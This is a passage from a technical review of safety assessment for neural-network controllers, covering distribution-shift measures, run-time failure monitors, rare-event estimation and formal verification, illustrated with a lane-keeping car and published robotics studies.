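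The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, or about 0.693, for distributions that do not overlap. It requires density estimates, and its upper limit hides large differences. If the nominal car never moves more than 1 cm per step, a car that always moves 10 cm and one that always moves 10 m both have a divergence of ln 2 from the nominal car.

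The Wasserstein distance would distinguish those two cars, because it depends on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a single quantity and two equally long recordings, an engineer can sort both lists, pair the values in order and average the gaps, without estimating a density. However, a rare, large action barely changes the average. With many quantities at once, the result depends on how the engineer weighs metres against degrees, and the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of quantities.

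Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel k, a function that is close to 1 for similar observations and close to 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ from Q. It works directly on recordings, even of images or whole trajectories, but a badly chosen kernel can hide a change. A common choice is exp(−(a − b)²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is the kernel's width. With a width of 5 cm, doubling the lane-keeping noise gives an MMD of 0.31. With a width of 1 m it gives 0.007, because almost all the car's movements then count as similar.

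### Distance and risk

None of these formulas contains the unsafe set, so a large distance need not mean a large risk. With V for the variance of the lane-keeping car's offset y and σ² for that of the reading error ε, the variance of its action u = −0.1(y + ε) is

Var(u) = 0.01(V + σ²).

Under nominal conditions this is 0.01 × (0.0132 + 0.25) = 0.00263 m². Doubling the steering response raises V to 0.0278, so the variance of the action rises to 0.00278, or 1.056 times its nominal value. Doubling the noise multiplies both V and σ² by four. For two Gaussians with mean zero and a variance ratio r,

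D(P‖Q) = ½(r − 1 − ln r),

which gives 0.0007 nats for the doubled steering and 0.81 for the doubled noise. The same formula gives the divergence of the car's positions, except for the misplaced camera, which shifts the mean.

| Change | Divergence of actions (nats) | Divergence of positions (nats) | Chance of being outside the lane, relative to nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera 20 cm off-centre | 0 | 1.52 | 1,400 times |
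| Steering response doubled | 0.0007 | 0.18 | 1,900 times |
| Noise 2.7% higher | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 2 times |
| Noise halved | 0.32 | 0.32 | Practically zero |
| Noise doubled | 0.81 | 0.81 | 50,000 times |

On this measure, halving the noise changes the actions over 400 times as much as doubling the steering does, although it makes the car safer. Doubling the steering and increasing the noise by 2.7% produce the same distribution of single actions, so no distance between such distributions can distinguish the two changes, even though one is about 900 times as dangerous as the other.

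The misplaced camera is even harder to detect. Once the car has settled 20 cm to the left, its readings have the same distribution as before, and so do whole sequences of readings and actions. A monitor that records only readings and actions cannot detect the fault, however much data it collects. Comparing the car's positions reveals the fault, but even the divergence of positions does not rank the risks correctly.

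### Inputs, actions or trajectories

Comparing inputs is the safest test because engineers can do it before they let the controller act. But many input changes don't affect the network's actions, and a dynamics shift may hardly alter the inputs. Comparing actions filters out the input changes that have no effect. Both methods compare single values, so neither accounts for timing.

Suppose the lane-keeping errors have a standard deviation of 0.69 m and a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next. The car's individual movements then have their nominal distribution, with a standard deviation of 5.1 cm, so all four distances are zero. But the car is outside its lane 22% of the time, because it makes many successive movements in the same direction. The correlation between successive movements rises from −0.05 to 0.80, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the nominal and shifted distributions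 of pairs of successive movements is 0.56 nats.

Whole trajectories contain the most information about safety, but they have so many dimensions that estimating their distribution takes a lot of data. A practical compromise is to compare one relevant summary, such as the car's greatest offset in each minute.

### Simulated and real flights of an octorotor

In *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection*, Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2024) compared simulated and real flights of a roughly 10 kg octorotor, a drone with eight propellers. A network trained in simulation adjusted the drone's target velocity every half second to counteract the wind. After five real flights on two routes, they simulated the same routes with the wind they had estimated for each flight.

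| Route | Flights | Mean deviation from route | Greatest deviation | Time more than 2 m off route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Simulated | 0.49 m | 2.00 m | 0% |
| Short | Real | 1.18 m | 4.62 m | 15.9% |
| Long | Simulated | 0.54 m | 2.04 m | 0.2% |
| Long | Real | 1.29 m | 4.99 m | 20.7% |

The real drone strayed more than twice as far from the route on average. It always stayed within 5 m of the route, so whether it flew safely depends on how far it is allowed to stray.

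Coursey and colleagues then calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence for each measurement and found the largest for the drone's heading. In simulation the drone always faced the same way, but the real autopilot turned it towards the next waypoint. The network still appeared to work adequately, and its corrections still pointed against the estimated wind. The drone's position had only a small divergence, although its deviation from the route had more than doubled. This is probably because an extra metre off course hardly changes the distribution of positions over a route tens or hundreds of metres long.

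The divergences helped to find a difference in set-up but were a poor guide to how far the drone strayed. Coursey and colleagues then trained another network on simulated flights to predict the next state, so that they could see where along the route the difference occurred. Its errors on the real flights were largest when the drone flew south, facing the opposite way from the simulation.

### Estimating the loss on transfer

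Engineers may also want to know how much a controller's performance will drop when conditions change. Training scores overestimate performance in new conditions because training partly fits the controller to the particular simulations it used. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduces SPOTA, an algorithm that estimates this drop in performance while training is under way.

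SPOTA estimates the optimality gap, which is how much worse a candidate controller performs, averaged over all the simulated variations, than the best controller could. For example, a gain of 0.095 is best for the lane-keeping car with gusts and ordinary steering. If half the cars have doubled steering, this gain gives an average squared offset of 299 cm². The best common gain, 0.067, gives 280 cm², so the optimality gap is 19 cm². For a neural network nobody knows the best controller, so SPOTA estimates the gap by sampling:

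1. Train a candidate controller on a set of randomly varied simulations.
2. Draw new sets of simulations and train a reference controller on each, starting from the candidate.
3. Run the candidate on the same sets and calculate how much better each reference performs.
4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the average difference. Stop if it is below a chosen limit β, and otherwise start again with more simulations.

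According to sim2realai's *Quantifying the Transferability of Sim-to-Real Control Policies* (2019), the resulting controller loses at most β in total reward, with a chosen probability, when it is moved to another simulation drawn from the same random range. The guarantee is approximate and does not cover a real robot with friction or delays outside that range. It also depends on good reference controllers, because the estimated gap is too small if training fails to find them.

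### Robustness curves

A robustness curve shows how a network's error grows with the noise in its inputs. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) repeatedly add Gaussian noise to a network's test inputs and find the mean squared error that 95% of the trials stay below. They divide this by the error on clean inputs and plot the ratio against the size of the noise, measured in standard deviations of each input.

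The curves of error against noise level are roughly S-shaped. The error grows slowly while the network is close to linear over the range of the noise, then rises steeply, and levels off when noise dominates the output. With noise on every numerical input, the error doubled at a noise level of 0.05 for a network fitted to cancer death rates, 0.15 for one that reads handwritten digits and 0.30 for one that classifies breast tumours. For a network that predicts heart disease, it had not quite doubled at a level of 1.

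Levene and Harris also rank the networks after rescaling all the curves to the same height. The cancer-mortality network ranks first of five, although its error doubled at the lowest noise level, and the heart-disease network ranks fourth. The original curves are therefore more useful than the ranking for choosing a controller.

The study used fixed data sets, without a feedback loop. It suggests twice the baseline error as one possible tolerance, but that could be far too generous for a controller. In the lane-keeping example, 41% more noise doubles the mean squared error of the movements but makes the car about 1,300 times as likely to be outside its lane.

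### Novelty detectors

Conditions can also change after testing, so some systems measure the shift while they operate. A run-time monitor calculates a score from the observations and actions so far, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) evaluates monitors by how often they raise an alarm in successful runs and how early they raise one in failed runs.

A novelty detector scores how much an input differs from the training data. One common type compresses each image, reconstructs it and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of novelty. In *SAFE-OCC*, Pulsipher, Coutinho and colleagues (2022) warn that such a detector may flag changes that hardly affect the network it protects, because it learns its own features. Their detector instead uses features that the protected network computes, and learns a boundary around the values that occur in training.

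Novelty detection fails if the inputs lack the relevant information. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car trained without emergency vehicles, which cannot distinguish an ambulance from a large white car. It drives on with high confidence when it should pull over. Ramakrishnan and colleagues train a separate model on corrections and demonstrations to predict where such errors are likely. This can work only if the errors correlate with something the car can detect, such as a vehicle's size or colour.

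### Uncertainty scores

Another approach measures how poorly the training data cover the current situation. Engineers often train several networks and use their disagreement as the score, but this is expensive for large models. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, calculate a score from a single trained model:

s(z) = 1 − k(z)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(z).

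Here z is the model's internal features for the current observation, k(z) lists the similarity between z and the features of each training observation, and K contains the similarities among the training observations. λ is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. The score is close to 1 far from the training data and close to 0 near it.

They tested this on SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, in simulated LIBERO tasks. For each change to the starting observation, they measured the probability that an altered observation would score higher than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is chance. The rank correlation between this probability and the loss of success was 0.75 to 0.79 for two versions of the new score and for the disagreement between two trained models. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both put the changes in the same order.

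The relationship between detection scores and loss of success was far from exact. A score for the wrist camera alone detected mild image noise with a probability of 0.82, although the noise caused no observed loss of success. Among the changes that one score detected almost perfectly, some reduced success by less than 20 percentage points and others caused complete failure. One version of the whole-model score could not detect a 3 cm error in the arm's reported position (0.50), but a separate score for the arm readings always detected it.

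Keller and colleagues studied one model in simulation and chose the changes themselves, so the correlations may not hold elsewhere. They also did not measure how often the scores would raise false alarms over a whole run.

### Calibrated predictions of safety

Unfamiliarity is only indirect evidence of danger. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) instead use recent camera images to predict the probability that a system will be safe a given number of steps later. These predictions are calibrated if, for example, a car stays on the track in about 90% of the cases where the predicted probability is 90%.

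To put a margin on each prediction, they divide held-out predictions into groups, draw many samples from each group and compare each sample's average prediction with its share of safe outcomes. The margin is set so that this difference falls within it for 95% of the samples. On a simulated racing car, a simulated cart with a pole and a small real car, the margins covered the true error in 96% to 98.5% of cases. They averaged 4 to 9 percentage points either side of the prediction. That is narrow enough to help spot an imminent exit from the track, but far too wide for a failure as rare as the lane-keeping car's.

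The margins, like the guarantee of TaxiNet's failure detector, hold only while the data distribution stays the same. Mao and colleagues separately tested the network that classifies images as safe or unsafe. For the racing car, it classified 0.42% of unsafe images as safe under normal conditions and 52.78% under a strong shift. Adapting the network to each new image, by making its predictions agree across altered copies of that image, reduced the error rate under the strong shift to 7.07%.

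### False alarms

A monitor can be good at telling dangerous moments from safe ones and still raise too many alarms. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a monitor on the internal activations of the model OpenVLA. Within failed runs, it scored a step shortly before failure higher than another step about 97% of the time. But it also averaged 3.32 separate warnings per run when the images were unaltered. They fitted and tested the monitor on the same tasks and starting states, so it may do worse on new ones.

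The value of an alarm also depends on how often the controller fails. *OGAM* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks how a model's attention moves between objects. Across four vision-language-action models given reworded instructions, it stopped 87% to 100% of failing runs and 3% to 5% of successful ones. OpenVLA failed in 67 of 130 runs. The monitor stopped 58 of these and 3 successful runs, so 95% of its stops were justified. OpenVLA-OFT failed in only 15 runs. The monitor stopped 13 of these and 5 successful runs, so only 72% of its stops were justified. If only one run in 1,000 failed, about one stop in 50 would be justified at the same detection rates.

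Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculate how many false alarms are affordable when every alarm stops the robot and restarts the task. The break-even share of successful runs with a false alarm is

f* = [p/(1 − p)] · d·c·(T − t)/(Δ + C).

- p is the share of runs that fail, and d is the share of failures that the monitor detects.
- T − t is the average number of steps saved by stopping a failing run early, and c is the cost of a step.
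- Δ is the cost of a reset minus the steps that the interrupted run still needed, and C is the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start without a monitor.

In simulated tests, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately could raise false alarms in only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs before it became worse than having no monitor. A simple monitor set to a 5% false-alarm rate was worse than having none.

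This calculation counts only time and resets, and every failed run in the tests ran out of time. If a failure could injure someone, each correct alarm would be worth much more, and a far higher rate of false alarms would be acceptable.

### Slow drift

Pulsipher and colleagues point out that conditions may become unfamiliar gradually. Suppose the lane-keeping car's camera slips sideways by 1 mm a day. A monitor that compares each day with the previous one will never detect a noticeable change, but after 200 days the camera will be 20 cm off-centre.

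Comparing each day with a fixed set of nominal recordings solves this problem only if the recordings include a quantity whose distribution changes. Here the readings and actions keep their nominal distributions, so the engineer needs to measure the car's position independently. One hour of accurate measurements gives the average offset with a standard error of about 3 mm, which is enough to detect a slip of 1 cm. A slip of that size raises the chance of leaving the lane by only about a tenth.

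### What to do on an alarm

The best response depends on which options can still succeed. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted simulated runs from saved moments and tried different responses from each. Of 66 failed runs by OpenVLA-OFT, 14 included a moment from which letting the model continue would probably have succeeded at least half the time. The number rose to 34 when they also allowed a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, releases any object it is holding and moves back before the model resumes. In other tests, the script made recovery less likely.

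Switching to a stronger model helps only if that model can handle the changed conditions. When Keller and colleagues blacked out the wrist camera, a model trained for such changes succeeded in 50% of runs, while the original model succeeded in none. When they hid most of the target object from the main camera, the supposedly stronger model's success rate was 9 percentage points lower than the original's.

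A simpler controller can also take over. Shahna and Mattila (2025), in *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control*, built such a system for a 6,000 kg wheeled robot:

1. A neural network sets the motor speeds as long as the error in wheel speed stays within a limit, which narrows to 2 cm per second after the start.
2. If the error reaches this limit, an adaptive controller takes over for the rest of the session. It is less accurate, but Shahna and Mattila proved that it remains stable under disturbances within the motors' capacity.
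3. If the error then exceeds a wider limit, the system shuts the robot down.

In a test on an S-shaped path, a disturbance that added 15% to the robot's motor commands pushed the error past the first limit. The adaptive controller then took over and kept the wheel speeds close to their targets. The one-way switch prevents the system from alternating between controllers, but it also means that a single brief disturbance reduces accuracy until the session ends.

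The stability proof concerns wheel speed, so it does not guarantee that the robot avoids a wall or a person. Both controllers and both limits rely on the same speed sensors, so a faulty sensor could give all of them wrong readings. The lane-keeping car with the misplaced camera would have the same problem, since its measured offset still averages zero. A fallback for that fault needs a separate position sensor and must take over while the car can still return to its lane.

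## Estimating and bounding the probability of unsafe behaviour

A monitor can detect that conditions have changed, but anyone deciding whether to deploy a controller also needs to know how often it will enter the unsafe set. The simplest way to estimate this is to simulate many runs and count the failures.

### Counting failures

If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n trials without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure probability. Showing that the probability is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails.

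*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) simulated a commercial self-driving truck while another vehicle cut in ahead of it, and added random errors to the other vehicle's perceived position. The truck never collided in 2,000 runs, which gives an upper limit of 0.15% on the probability of a collision under these conditions. The runs took 26 hours, so 3 million runs would take about four and a half years on the same equipment.

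The steps of a drive should not be counted as separate trials, because they are not independent. The lane-keeping car takes 3 million steps in only 83 hours, but each offset is 90% of the previous one plus a small new error, and some conditions last for the whole drive. If one car in 50 has a misplaced camera, 3 million steps in a car with a well-placed camera provide no information about the risk from misplaced cameras.

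Each trial should therefore be a whole drive, with a newly sampled starting position, conditions and errors. A hundred one-hour drives without an exit give an upper limit of 3% on the probability of an exit per drive. The lane-keeping car's mean exit time is 220 hours, so its true probability is about 0.45%.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common in simulation and then corrects the probability estimate for this. Let p(x) be the probability density of a sequence of errors x in service.

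1. Choose another density q(x) under which failures are frequent.
2. Simulate runs with errors drawn from q.
3. Give each failed run the weight p(x)/q(x) and each safe run the weight zero.
4. Average the weights over all runs.

The average is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability if q can produce every failure that p can.

For the lane-keeping car, a good q shifts each random error by the error at the same step on the most likely path out of the lane, such as 1.14 m at the last step and 1.03 m at the step before. About half the runs then end beyond the right-hand line, each with a weight of at most 1.1 in a million. About 600 runs are enough to estimate the probability of ending beyond that line with a standard error of 10%, and doubling the estimate gives the probability for both sides. Plain simulation would need about 600 million runs for the same accuracy.

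The doubling is necessary because, under this q, the car would have to be more than ten standard deviations from its average position to leave on the left, so the simulation would never show it. Without the doubling, the estimate would be half the true value, and the spread of the weights would not reveal the error. An engineer can mix several densities to cover several failure modes, but only those that somebody has thought of or found. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) warns that choosing a good sampling distribution can be difficult.

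Recent methods try to find q automatically. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds adaptive exploration to reach critical regions that the system seldom enters under nominal conditions. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) address agents that draw their actions at random. They alter the model's weights until the rare event becomes common, then use the altered model as q. They tested the method on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. The method estimates the risk that arises from the agent's randomness, not the risk from its sensors.

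### Splitting

Splitting, also called subset simulation, divides the way to a failure into stages:

1. Simulate 1,000 runs and find the offset that the worst 10% exceed.
2. Keep those 100 runs and make small random changes to their errors, accepting only changed runs that still exceed this offset. Continue until there are 1,000 runs again.
3. Find the offset that the worst 10% of the new runs exceed, and repeat until the level reaches the unsafe set.
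4. Multiply the shares from all the stages.

The rule for making changes in step 2 must preserve the original noise distribution. For the lane-keeping car, the levels are about 19, 30, 38, 45, 51 and 56 cm, each with a share of 10%. About 17% of the last group exceed 60 cm. Multiplying these shares gives a probability of 1.7 in 10 million, from about 7,000 runs. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) attributes the method's efficiency to replacing one rare event with a sequence of more frequent ones.

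Splitting can miss failures that don't pass through the stages. Suppose the sensor is also off by 8 m once in a million readings, as in the earlier example of a single large error. The resulting exits would make the true risk about 20 times as high. But the first 1,000 runs are unlikely to contain such a reading, and small changes to ordinary errors seldom create one, so the method would probably still return 1.7 in 10 million.

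Knowledge of a system's structure can save even more runs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. About 3 million samples are enough to estimate each probability, and multiplying the three probabilities gives 10⁻¹⁸. This works only if the conditions are independent. If low sun can cause all three at once, the true probability could be many orders of magnitude higher.

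### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable disturbances that lead to failure. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the method to ships and describes it as a reinforcement-learning problem in which an adversarial agent chooses the disturbances. In the version that Warner and colleagues used, the agent's reward at each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. A run that ends without a collision brings a large penalty, though a smaller one if the truck came close to colliding.

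A perfect search on the lane-keeping car would find the most likely path to failure already calculated, with errors that rise to 1.14 m. This would give one example of a failure and its likelihood, but not the total probability of failure.

Warner and colleagues compared this search with diffusion-based failure sampling. That method trains a generative model on random sequences of errors, keeps the 30% of the model's samples that bring the truck closest to another vehicle, retrains on those and repeats.

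| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

Both methods deliberately favour harmful errors, so neither percentage is the truck's collision rate. The stress test needed less computation, but its failures tended to follow one pattern, a problem called mode collapse. Diffusion-based sampling found more varied failures, with errors about as likely as those in ordinary random runs. Four of its nine collisions required harder braking than the truck could manage. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

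The truck's planner chooses and optimises paths by explicit rules, but both searches need only its inputs and outputs, so they can also test a neural network. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* names collision avoidance as one of the first uses of adaptive stress testing and notes that such searches give no guarantee, since they do not cover every scenario. If a search finds no failures, the controller may be safe or the search may have been poor.

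### Small unsafe regions

The limits of sampling matter most when unsafe inputs are concentrated in a small part of the input space. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) found such concentrations in trained controllers and concluded that standard tests were unlikely to discover them. Their tool, ProVe, divides the input space into boxes and calculates bounds on the network's output for each. If the bounds are too wide to decide whether a box is safe, the tool splits the box further.

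The result is the share of the input space in which the network breaks a given rule. This share is not the probability of failure in service, because a region covering 0.01% of the space could contain 10% of the readings that actually occur. The calculation becomes hard for large networks. Deciding whether any input breaks a rule is NP-complete, and measuring how many do is at least as hard as counting the solutions to the logic puzzles described earlier.

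### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains every state the system can be in at a given step. To prove safety, a tool calculates a larger set at each step that is certain to contain the reachable set, and checks that this larger set never overlaps the unsafe set.

Suppose the lane-keeping car starts within 10 cm of the centre and no reading error exceeds 0.5 m. If the offset is at most r metres at one step, it is at most 0.9r + 0.05 metres at the next. The offset therefore never exceeds 0.5 m, so the car never leaves its lane.

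A cruder tool might calculate limits on the position and the steering separately. It would not account for the fact that the steering always opposes the offset, apart from the error, so its limit would be r + 0.1(r + 0.5) = 1.1r + 0.05. This limit passes 0.6 m after seven steps, so the tool could not prove that the car is safe. An inconclusive result therefore doesn't show that a controller is dangerous.

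If an engineer cuts off the Gaussian errors at 2.5 m, even the exact reachable set crosses the line after three steps, because it includes runs in which every error is extreme and in the same direction, however improbable.

In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues measure safety by the size of the reachable set and the greatest deviation from the planned path, because a stable car can still swerve out of its lane before it settles.

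#### How much current tools can verify

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, analyse the network and the dynamics together and split the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. They tested their tool, CLIPPER, on 12 standard problems. It proved safety or success in six of the eight problems whose requirements hold, and calculated reachable sets for the remaining four of the 12. The table shows the eight problems whose requirements hold.

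| Problem | State variables | Hidden neurons | Steps | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 50 (5 s) | 0.5 s |
| Cart with a rotating actuator | 4 | 300 | 20 (20 s) | 0.7 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 192 | 30 (3 s) | 3.5 s |
| Simple car model | 4 | 500 | 50 (10 s) | 79 s |
| Robot navigation, adversarially trained | 4 | 128 | 30 (6 s) | 106 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 128 | 30 (6 s) | 865 s |
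| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 (40 s) | Inconclusive |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 50 (5 s) | Inconclusive |

No other tool in the comparison solved a problem that CLIPPER could not, so the largest network in a successful proof had 500 hidden neurons. The longest horizon was 50 steps, which is five seconds for the lane-keeping car. Vision-language-action models are far larger, and network size is only part of the difficulty, as the two navigation networks show. The problems in the comparison also contain almost no noise, and many of the proofs cover only a small range of starting states. In the simple car model, for example, the starting position varies by 0.05 units in each direction.

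Cameras make verification much harder. Akinwande and colleagues also studied an emergency braking system in which a generative network replaces the camera. Earlier work had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, which still leaves more than a quarter of all cells undecided. A simple calculation of the braking distance was enough to settle 1,105 of the 1,116, so analysing the network settled only 11 more.

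### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate can take account of how probable the errors are. It is a function B of the state with three properties:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 everywhere in the unsafe set.
- From any state, the expected value of B rises by at most c in one step.

The probability of entering the unsafe set within T steps is then at most B(x₀) + cT, where x₀ is the starting state. This is because a non-negative quantity with a low average can only rarely reach 1. If c is zero, the same bound holds however long the system runs. The lane-keeping car is certain to leave its lane eventually, so a useful certificate for it needs a positive c.

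The bound can be far above the true risk if B is a poor choice. For a car that starts at the lane centre, B(y) = (y/0.6)² gives c = 0.0025/0.36, or about 0.007, and the bound reaches 69% after ten seconds. With B(y) = e^(32(y² − 0.36)), c is about 1.5 in a million, so the bound for an hour is 5.5%, compared with a true risk of about 0.45%.

For a neural-network controller, nobody can usually find a good B by hand. In the 2024 framework of Zhi and colleagues, B is itself a neural network:

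1. Train B to satisfy the conditions at the points of a grid of states.
2. Check the conditions between the points as well, using the Lipschitz constants of B, the controller and the dynamics.
3. If the check fails, add the states where it failed to the training data, refine the grid and repeat.

The framework first tries to prove that the system never enters the unsafe set. If that fails, it calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that the system stays safe, first over unlimited time and then over a fixed number of steps.

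Zhi and colleagues tested the method on four small tasks, including the pendulum and the pole on a cart, with uniform noise on the observed state. With noise of up to 0.01 on the cart task, they could prove complete safety only after relaxing the conditions to look two steps ahead. With noise of up to 0.03, some simulated runs failed, so no such proof was possible. The simulated safety rates fell within the calculated bounds in all four tasks, and finding an ordinary certificate for these bounds took between 5 and 48 minutes. Because the method needs a grid of states, the computation it requires rises steeply with the number of state variables. Its guarantee holds only for the stated noise distribution.

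### Predicting risk in new conditions

Conditions in service often differ from those in tests in how common they are. O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019), in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, reuse the test results by dividing the possible scenarios into regions and giving each region its expected weight in service:

predicted failure rate = Σ (share of region in service) × (failure rate of region in tests).

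Suppose 1% of test drives with the lane-keeping car had doubled steering, and 10% of drives in service will have it. The average share of time outside the lane was about 0.0003% in the tests, and the formula predicts about 0.003% in service. The method has four conditions:

- Numbers describe each scenario.
- These numbers include everything that affects the outcome.
- The engineer knows how often each scenario occurs in tests and in service.
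- Tests and service cover the same range of scenarios, with at least one test in every region.

O'Brien and colleagues applied the method to a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting a moving obstacle. They ran 100,000 tests and divided the scenarios into 1,000 regions by the obstacle's speed, its starting time and the goal's position. In four new sets of conditions, the predicted rates of success, harmless failure and collision were all within 2 percentage points of the observed rates.

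Every collision in the tests occurred with a distant goal. Limiting the goal position given to the network cut collisions from 5.47% to 0.007% of runs under the original test conditions. An error of 2 percentage points would be almost 300 times the lower rate, so the experiment does not show that reweighting can predict rare failures.

The formula fails for conditions with no test data. Suppose 1% of drives in service take place in low sun, but no test drives did. Low sun gives successive reading errors a correlation of 0.9, and the car is outside its lane 9% of the time in these conditions. This adds 0.09 percentage points to the average failure rate, nearly 30 times the predicted total, but the formula includes no failure rate for low sun and provides no way to estimate one.

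Without tests, a region that makes up 1% of service could add between 0 and 1% to the probability that a drive fails. A hundred independent drives there without a failure would reduce the upper bound to 0.03%. One successful test meets the fourth condition but provides almost as little information as no test, because the formula then gives the region a failure rate of zero.

#### When an earlier analysis no longer applies

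A formal analysis can also depend on outdated test data. In *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*, Fan and Lin (2025) modelled a robot whose neural network predicts collisions. A separate controller makes the robot move or wait, depending on the prediction. They measured the network's error rates, entered them into a probabilistic model of the robot and calculated a safety probability of 93.51%, above the required 90%.

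After the inputs shifted, the network missed 92% of impending collisions, up from 5%, although neither the network nor the controller had changed. With the new error rates, the same model gave a safety probability of 78.78%, about 15 percentage points lower than the original calculation, which no longer described the robot.

In longer simulations with shifted inputs, the robot was safe in 78.6% of cases with the original network and 81.2% with random guesses. Guessing also made the robot slower, which may explain part of the difference. When Fan and Lin monitored the network, retrained it and recalculated the controller's settings, the robot was safe in 90.5% of cases. This repair needs examples from the new conditions, so the robot can operate unsafely before the repair takes effect.

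### Combining simulated and real runs

Real runs show what the simulator gets wrong, but they are expensive. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) asks whether a few real runs and many simulated ones can together give a valid confidence interval for real performance. A standard statistical approach is to simulate the same scenarios as the real runs and use the differences as a correction:

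estimated failure rate = failure rate in many simulations + average of (real result − simulated result),

where a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0.

Suppose a robot fails in 10% of 100,000 simulated runs. In 100 paired runs, it fails three times only in reality and once only in simulation. The failure rate in these pairs is 2 percentage points higher in reality, so the estimated real failure rate is 12%, with a standard error of about 2 points. The same 12% estimate from the 100 real runs alone would have a standard error of about 3.2 points. It would take about 270 real runs to match the precision of the combined method.

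This saving depends on the simulator predicting most individual outcomes correctly. For rare failures, the number of real runs is again the main limit. Even if all 100 pairs agree, the simulator could still miss a failure that occurs in up to 3% of real runs, by the same 3/n rule, and more simulations cannot reduce that figure.

### The assumption of known noise and conditions

All these estimates and bounds assume that the noise and the conditions are known, or that the tests sample them fairly. Importance sampling needs the true density p(x), a barrier certificate needs the expected value of B under the true noise, and reweighting needs the true mix of scenarios. A small mistake in these assumptions can cause a large error in the result. If successive errors in the lane-keeping example have a correlation of only 0.1, treating them as independent underestimates how often the car is outside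 its lane by a factor of about ten.

Warner and colleagues chose a distribution as an upper limit on the truck's sensor noise, without measuring it, and argued that a sensor with smaller errors should be at least as safe. But their model treats the errors at different steps as independent, and real errors may persist from one step to the next. In the lane-keeping example, a sensor whose errors had a standard deviation of 0.3 m instead of 0.5 m, but a correlation of 0.9 between them, would put the car outside its lane about 0.5% of the time, almost 30,000 times the nominal figure.

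Allowing for more uncertainty about the noise can make a guarantee too weak to use. For example, if the noise distribution is uncertain by 10 cm, the bound of Adams and colleagues allows an error of up to 10 cm in the distribution of the lane-keeping car's positions. In some distributions within that range, the car is outside its lane almost a quarter of the time.
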